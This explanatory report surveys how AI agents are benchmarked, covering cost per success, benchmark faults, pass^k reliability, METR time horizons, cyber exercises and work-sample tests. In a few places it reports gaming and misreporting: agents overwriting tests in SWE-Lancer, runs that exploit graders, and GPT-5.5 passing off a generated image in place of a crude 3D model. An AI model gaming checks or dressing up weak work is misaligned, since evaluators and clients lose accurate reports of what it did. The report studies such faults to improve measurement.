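In the Hermes harness, Sol cost 32 cents per attempt and completed 32.1% of the tasks in full, while Luna cost 1.8 cents and completed 23.7%. The formula gives these costs per success:

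| Cost of dealing with each failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.08 |
| $0.10, for an automatic test | $1.21 | $0.40 |
| $5, for six minutes of a person's time at $50 an hour | $11.57 | $16.15 |

Luna scores lower than Sol but is the better purchase unless a person, rather than a program, has to check the results. The two cost the same when a failure costs about 84 cents, an approximate figure because the success rates come from a single run of each task. The formula also omits the cost of unfinished work, and Luna leaves more work unfinished.

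### Faults in agentic benchmarks

All of these comparisons depend on working tasks and accurate grading. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agentic benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. Seven had faulty grading, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

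| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
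| WebArena (web tasks) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on the browser tasks |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o on the airline tasks. If every model benefits equally from this kind of fault, the gaps between their scores shrink. Suppose every model automatically passes 38% of tasks, and two models solve 40% and 60% of the rest. They score about 63% and 75%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 12. A fault that only some agents exploit, such as the one in SWE-Lancer's tests, could reverse the ranking.

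In their July 2025 audit, Zhu and colleagues list faults in ten benchmarks but report repairs only to an eleventh, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites. Its grader had counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. For another type, a shortcut let agents pass without carrying out the attack. Fixing the faults cut the overestimate by 33 points.

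More recent tests have similar problems. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. One task from SWE-bench Pro required exact labels and log messages that were not in its instructions. The reviewers repaired some of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest, which is a good reason to prefer the reviewed collection, Harbor-Index, to the original benchmarks. Agentic tests are closer to real work, but they also have more parts that can break.

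### From one agent to a team

Some companies deploy agents in teams, and results for a single agent may not apply to a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets on the test data. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

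The team scored 59 points lower than the single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview would have needed a single-agent lead of about 58 points over Sonnet 4.6 to stay ahead of it in a team. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points, while the others lost 12 to 17. Neither the single-agent score nor the drop on one task was enough to predict how a team would do on another task.

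Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program, notice missed patients and fix the problem. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on that task, but much less on the recommender. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification usually closed most of the gap.

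The experiment measured how agents balanced safety against cost. The teams that caught fewer cases also saved more money, so the experiment is evidence that a team can behave differently from its members, but not that teams get less work done. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

### Should rankings compare models or products?

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out the most that AI can do. With a standard harness, a model doesn't score higher just because its developer built better software. Using the same harness also prevents evaluators from tuning a separate one for each model, which would make the scores partly a measure of the tuning.

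Critics reply that no harness is neutral. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 solved 19.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 28.0% in OpenAI's own Codex. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 9.8% in Terminus-2 and 8.5% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 led by about 10 points when both models used Terminus-2 and by nearly 20 when they used Codex and Claude Code. The second comparison may be unfair to GLM 5.2, because Claude Code is a rival company's product. Each task is worth 1.2 points, so GLM 5.2's two scores differ by about one task. A weak harness can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. According to TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard declared CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, solved after a researcher submitted a harness based on Claude Code.

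Using one well-chosen harness for all models may give scores close to those from choosing the best harness for each. When Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model instead of a common one, average scores on new tasks changed by no more than 0.14 points, and the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly found that OpenCode suited all three models tested about equally well, although other changes of harness reversed the models' order. Zhang and colleagues accept either a single harness for all models or a grid of several harnesses, provided evaluators publish the details.

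Which comparison to use depends on what the buyer can change. Someone who will use Codex or Claude Code as sold should compare the products, and Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that product rankings are highly reliable for the kinds of tasks tested. A company that builds its own agent needs to know which model will work well in its own harness, which no public ranking has used. A ranking averaged over several harnesses can narrow the choice to a few models, which the company can then test in its own harness.

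## Repeated runs and long tasks: measuring reliability and task length

*Harness-Bench* ran each combination of model and harness once per task, which is common because agent runs are expensive. One run per task is enough to estimate an average success rate, but not to tell whether an agent that handled a refund correctly once would do so again. Evaluators have to repeat tasks to measure that reliability, and they need tasks of known length to measure how long a job an agent can manage.

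### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, a measure called pass^8. For an agent with an 80% chance, pass^8 is 17%. If the first agent instead always solved the same 90% of tasks and always failed the rest, its average score would still be 90%, but its pass^8 would rise to 90%.

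| Agent | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 (the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts) anywhere from 43% to 90%. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks is more dependable than one with a 90% chance on each task, so ranking by average score can put agents in the wrong order for a user who needs repeatable results, even if every score is accurate. A user with a program that checks results and retries failures would prefer the second agent, because retries fix nearly all random failures within eight attempts but don't help an agent that fails the same tasks every time.

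Evaluators estimate pass^k by running each task several times and calculating the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, uses this method. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an unlucky set lowers it. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of every task, so it costs at least eight times as much as an ordinary test.

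### From τ-bench to wider measures of reliability

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a simulated customer-service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's rules while using tools to look up and change records. The grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The retail half has 115 tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address, and seven of the agent's 15 tools can alter the data.

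GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. A pass^8 somewhat below 25% would mean that it solved some tasks almost every time, since a 50% chance of success on every task would give only 0.4%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether two years of progress had made agents more reliable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

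The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with 12 metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | Low for outcomes in all models; agents chose similar types of action but in varying order |
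| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or the wording of the task changes | Most models coped with faults and new formats; rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | How well an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Newer models stated more realistic confidence, but often couldn't tell their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations |

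The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

The trend is flat partly because of how the researchers defined consistency. If a share *p̂* of the runs of a task succeed, its outcome consistency is (2*p̂* − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as an agent that passes all five, and an agent that passes three scores 0.04. A new model that passes three runs of a task its predecessor always failed therefore scores far lower than its predecessor on that task, though no user would prefer the old model. The researchers wanted to measure reliability independently of accuracy, and this definition is reasonable for that purpose. But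 pass^k, which gives no credit for reliable failure, is closer to what most users need.

The same definition may help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, since a small model that fails every hard task would look consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

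The leading models of all three companies had similar overall reliability. The study therefore gives little evidence that ordinary rankings hide large differences in reliability between the top American developers, although models varied a lot in their sensitivity to rewording. The study included no Chinese models and used one harness per benchmark, and 26 tasks are too few to distinguish models that perform similarly. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look steadier than they are in use.

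How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its output, but unacceptable for answering customers without supervision.

### Knowing when not to act

An unreliable agent is more useful if it warns users when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task and scored the ratings for calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure.

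An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, which is how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.

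A model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, by counting how often a model guesses rather than declining on the questions it can't answer correctly. In October and November 2026 the firm reported guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates differ far more than the models' overall scores. In October, Epoch AI's index put Opus 5.5 only slightly ahead of Argon, but Opus 5.5 guessed about 12 times as often. Suppose two models both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so that a scoring system that counts only correct answers would rate them equally. A model with a guessing rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. A model with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and declines to answer 38 times.

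This is good evidence that an accuracy ranking can miss a large difference in behavior, but the models were answering factual questions rather than doing agent work. A model that admits it doesn't know a date might still issue a refund it isn't sure about. The firm also ran some models at maximum reasoning effort and others at lower settings, which may have affected the rates.

### How METR measures a time horizon

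Running an agent repeatedly on the same task shows how reliably it completes work of that length. METR's time horizon combines results from tasks of many lengths to estimate the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

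The agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a high score by exploiting the grader, and correct the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the odds of success are

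(*h*/*t*)ᵝ.

The odds of success are 1 to 1 at *t* = *h*, the 50% point, and 4 to 1 at *t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), the 80% point. With a *β* of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons in the discussion of half-lives, 59 minutes and 15 minutes, imply a *β* of about 1.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The human times come from people who had never seen the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code well would often need less time.

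An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of succeeding six times in a row on a task picked at random from this group was therefore at least a third, compared with 1.6% if every run had an independent 50% chance of success. A user who has watched an agent complete a task several times has good reason to expect it to succeed at that task again, even near the limit of its ability.

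### Horizons of leading models

In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives four of those estimates and two later ones. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder.

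| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The January estimates predate a statistical correction that METR made in March. All six models now have stronger successors. As of May, METR's list ended with the early Mythos Preview and had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

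The Chinese models on METR's list are DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models and Kimi K2 Thinking. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking, the latest of them, in November 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how Chinese models compare now.

### Why the longest estimates are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When an agent completes most of even the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and estimating it may rely on extending the fitted curve past the tasks METR ran. A few more successes or failures can then change the result by many hours. Opus 4.6's interval spans a factor of 12, compared with less than three for o3.

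Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and used estimates for the other 26. According to Metavert, only five tasks in the collection take people 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

Changing the tasks affected the distances between models more than their order. With the enlarged collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell from about 2.1 to 1.5. All seven models for which METR listed both old and new estimates stayed in the same order, but their horizons ranged from under four minutes to over five hours, so the order was easy to preserve. Ndzomga also found that order was more stable than distances when predicting scores on agentic benchmarks.

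Errors in the human times have a similar effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if those times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their growth rate from one generation of models to the next changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same proportion, so is every model's horizon, and the ratios between models stay the same.

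An error that affects only the hardest tasks would change the ratios. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most capable people. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so the strongest models' horizons would be too short relative to other models'. Testing this requires data that METR has not published.

Equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal differences in ability, even when the ratios are accurate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less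 improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption, so ratios between models with horizons of several hours are easier to interpret.

METR has since added longer tasks, which it describes in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially on the new tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

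### Long tasks in cybersecurity

Security tests provide a more recent comparison between Chinese and American models on long tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step exercise in a simulated company network. The exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average step reached | Attempts that finished all 32 steps |
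|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |

Kimi K3 and the two best models have the same pass@10 score because each finished at least once in ten attempts. The estimated chance of finishing twice in a row is 0% for Kimi K3, and 33% and 47% for the other two. Ten attempts is a small sample, but two equally good models would produce a split as uneven as one success against seven only about 2% of the time.

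The difference per step may be quite small. By the simple formula for compounding errors, an agent would need to succeed on about 93% of steps to finish one time in ten, and on about 99% to finish seven times in ten. These percentages are only a rough guide because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can retry them.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The exercise was easier than a real network because it had a built-in route to the goal, no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms.

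The gap between two models can depend greatly on the stage of the work. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes figures from the Chinese company Z.ai comparing its open model GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so the odds of success were about three times as high for Mythos 5.

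In a separate timed test of attack development, Mythos 5 completed 181 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 completed 105. After six hours, the totals were 247 and 130. Mythos 5, the stronger model, also gained more from the extra four hours, completing another 66 tasks while GLM-5.3 completed another 25.

Because Z.ai reported these figures itself, the near-tie on CyberGym deserves more caution than Mythos 5's lead on the harder work. The company had a strong reason to publish the near-tie and much less reason to exaggerate that lead. Saturation alone doesn't explain the near-tie, because both models still failed about one task in six. The two may be equally good at finding flaws, or Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 heavily on tasks like CyberGym's. In either case, a buyer who relied on CyberGym alone would have missed a large difference on the next stage of the same job.

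### Unclear goals, other people and changing conditions

All of these tests give the agent a clear goal. METR chooses tasks that have complete instructions and that a program can grade, and acknowledges that most jobs are messier. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

The November update includes some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers rated. According to Newsroom America, the staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at open-ended work, but from a much lower level than in programming,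 and there are not yet enough results to tell whether they rank in the same order on it as on programming.

These tests only simulate the other people involved. In τ-bench, the customers are language models with a script, and they mainly make requests. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. An agent helping with a phone fault then has to keep track of changes the customer makes. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telehealth, according to *CAST*. Neither extension tests whether an agent can work with colleagues who disagree about what they want or who stop replying.

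Conditions also stay mostly fixed during these tests. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, renamed fields and changed date formats, most models scored close to the maximum. The researchers note that agents also face other changes in practice, and they recommend repeating the same tests over time as databases and tools change. In the network exercise, a defender who noticed the agent and closed off its route could have changed every model's result, and perhaps the gaps between their results.

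Time horizons on tidy tasks may therefore be far longer than horizons on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, tidy-task horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. Naam had no METR measurements for the newest models, so he projected their horizons from Epoch AI's index, which adds error. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But a 2.3-fold error in METR's human times, combined with the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, would explain only about a fivefold difference.

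## Work samples and field trials: measuring results in real jobs

Paid work often lacks the complete instructions and automatic grading of METR's tasks, and a client or manager judges whether it is good enough. To get closer to these conditions, some evaluators test agents on samples of professional work, and others measure the results when people use agents in their own jobs.

### GDPval: office tasks with a professional's version to beat

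GDPval is a set of 1,320 office tasks that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations, from editors to real estate brokers, in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them. One task is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with symbols for the amplifiers and monitors and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

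Experts compare the agent's files with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. A model's score is its share of wins and ties. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on 220 of the tasks, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. OpenAI built the test and a rival's model came first, which is some evidence that the grading was fair.

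By April 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these results come from the same 220 tasks, the standard errors are about 2.5 to 3 points, so the first three models are too close to rank, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly behind them.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. Every model works in the same harness, with a command line and a web browser. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), reports that an AI judge compares two models' files with each other instead of with a professional's. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. If one model leads another by *d* points, the judge should prefer its work with odds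 of 10^(*d*/400) to 1. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three models are tied. Realistic tasks therefore don't always show a large gap between closed and open models. But these tasks are public, and developers can practice on similar ones.

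The reasoning setting affected scores more than the choice among the top six models did. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at maximum effort and 1753 at the "xhigh" setting, a difference of 77 points, while 36 points separate first place from sixth.

The measured gap between two models also depends on how people or programs grade their work. When OpenAI's experts compared each model with a professional, GPT-5.5's odds of matching or beating the professional were 2.7 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GDPval-AA ratings in which GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 531 points, which implies odds of 21 to 1 in its favor when an AI judge compares their work directly. If both methods measured the same quality, the two figures should be similar. The AI judge, the common harness and the handling of ties could each explain part of the difference.

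### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from past work by freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reviewers kept 240 of 550 projects, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and was worth $633, although the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

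Three human reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. The best agent at launch completed only 2.5% of projects, and two reviewers who each rejected a random 97% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

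The highest scores on the July 2026 leaderboard were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 of 240 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 (20 projects) and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15 projects). Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. All three models now have successors.

The test compares products more than models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. A second agent criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5's tokens cost more and the researchers wanted most projects to finish within the limit. Earlier agents had $30 per project, and the first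 ones had only an hour and little relevant software, as Brand and Burnham point out. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from better conditions.

Testing Fable 5 on every project could cost $36,000 before grading, which is slow. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match their verdicts on older models. The judge passed far too many of the newer models' projects, 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models well, and its ranking had a 0.90 correlation with the human one. But it scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than a point apart and greatly overstated their lead over the older models.

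A judge can be misled by how a submission looks. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software, which agents are still bad at operating.

Agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so a time horizon describes these results poorly. Agents can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish some long coding jobs in minutes. Compounding errors may explain why an agent fails a longer version of a task, but they don't explain most of the differences in results between kinds of project.

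Both tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The agent gets one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in its files. It can't ask the client a question, so the scores don't reflect the weakness that Trinh and colleagues found in agents that must ask for missing information. The Remote Labor Index also favors projects that reviewers can judge by looking or listening, and it excludes work that requires talking to clients. Brand and Burnham expect agents that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but mostly to people who delegate separate tasks and check the results.

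### Does GPQA predict these results?

Seven models have published scores on both GPQA Diamond and GDPval-AA, and three of them also have Remote Labor Index results. The table also lists their scores on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines static and agentic tests.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Overall index | GDPval-AA (Elo) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 58.9 | 1748 | no result |
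| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 46.5 | 962 | no result |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 54.8 | 1494 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.9% | 55.0 | 1593 | no result |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 59.9 | 1760 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 51.2 | 1592 | no result |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 55.7 | 1600 | 8.3% |

The rank correlation between GPQA and GDPval-AA is −0.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second on GPQA but last on GDPval-AA by more than 500 points. GPT-5.5 scores higher than both Claude models on GPQA but lower than both on the Remote Labor Index.

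The table is better evidence that GPQA Diamond is saturated than that static tests put models in the wrong order. The seven models' scores on GPQA Diamond span only 2.6 points, or about five of its 198 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Their order is therefore partly luck, and the test is too easy to show which of them is best.

The overall index does much better. It ranks the seven models in the same order as GDPval-AA except that GPT-5.5 and Luna swap places, a correlation of 0.96. Some of that agreement is automatic because version 4 of the index included GDPval-AA. The overall index also ranks three models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, which it does not include. Three models would match by chance one time in six, so this only mildly supports the general-ability view.

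The index is less informative when two models tie. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index at about 40% of the cost. In late November, Fable 5.1 ranked ninth on GDPval-AA with 1767 points, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15, where the lowest score was 1730.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

SWE-bench Verified accepts a fix if it passes the tests, but a project's maintainers also have to read the code and work with it afterwards. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, written by agents from 2024 and 2025. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes. The agents could not respond to reviewers' comments, as a human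 contributor would, so some of the rejected fixes may have needed only small changes.

The share of tasks for which a model produces a usable fix is its pass rate multiplied by the share of its passing fixes that a maintainer would accept. Suppose two models pass the tests on 80% and 70% of tasks. If maintainers accept half of each model's passing fixes, the usable shares are 40% and 35%, and the ranking stays the same. If they accept 50% of the first model's passing fixes and 60% of the second's, the usable shares are 40% and 42%, and the ranking reverses. A high rejection rate therefore shows that test scores overstate useful output, but the ranking changes only if acceptance rates differ between models.

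FrontierCode, a private benchmark from the company Cognition, grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists results for six models on its main set and on DeepSWE, a public set of long programming tasks:

| Model | DeepSWE | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 53.4% |
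| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from second to last, and Fable 5 rises from fifth to a virtual tie for first. Differences in how clean the models' code is could explain these changes, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks. OpenAI's instructions to GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode asked for "clean, mergeable code", which may have raised its score. METR's design better isolates the effect of requiring maintainers' acceptance, because maintainers and automated tests judged the same fixes.

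### METR's trials with developers

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

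The slowdown is in the past, but the developers' mistaken estimates still matter because many companies judge their agents by asking the people who use them. Random assignment was more reliable than the developers' impressions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, says that newer tools probably speed developers up, but the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

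Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers six tasks, and AI saves 1 of the 12 hours, or about 8%.

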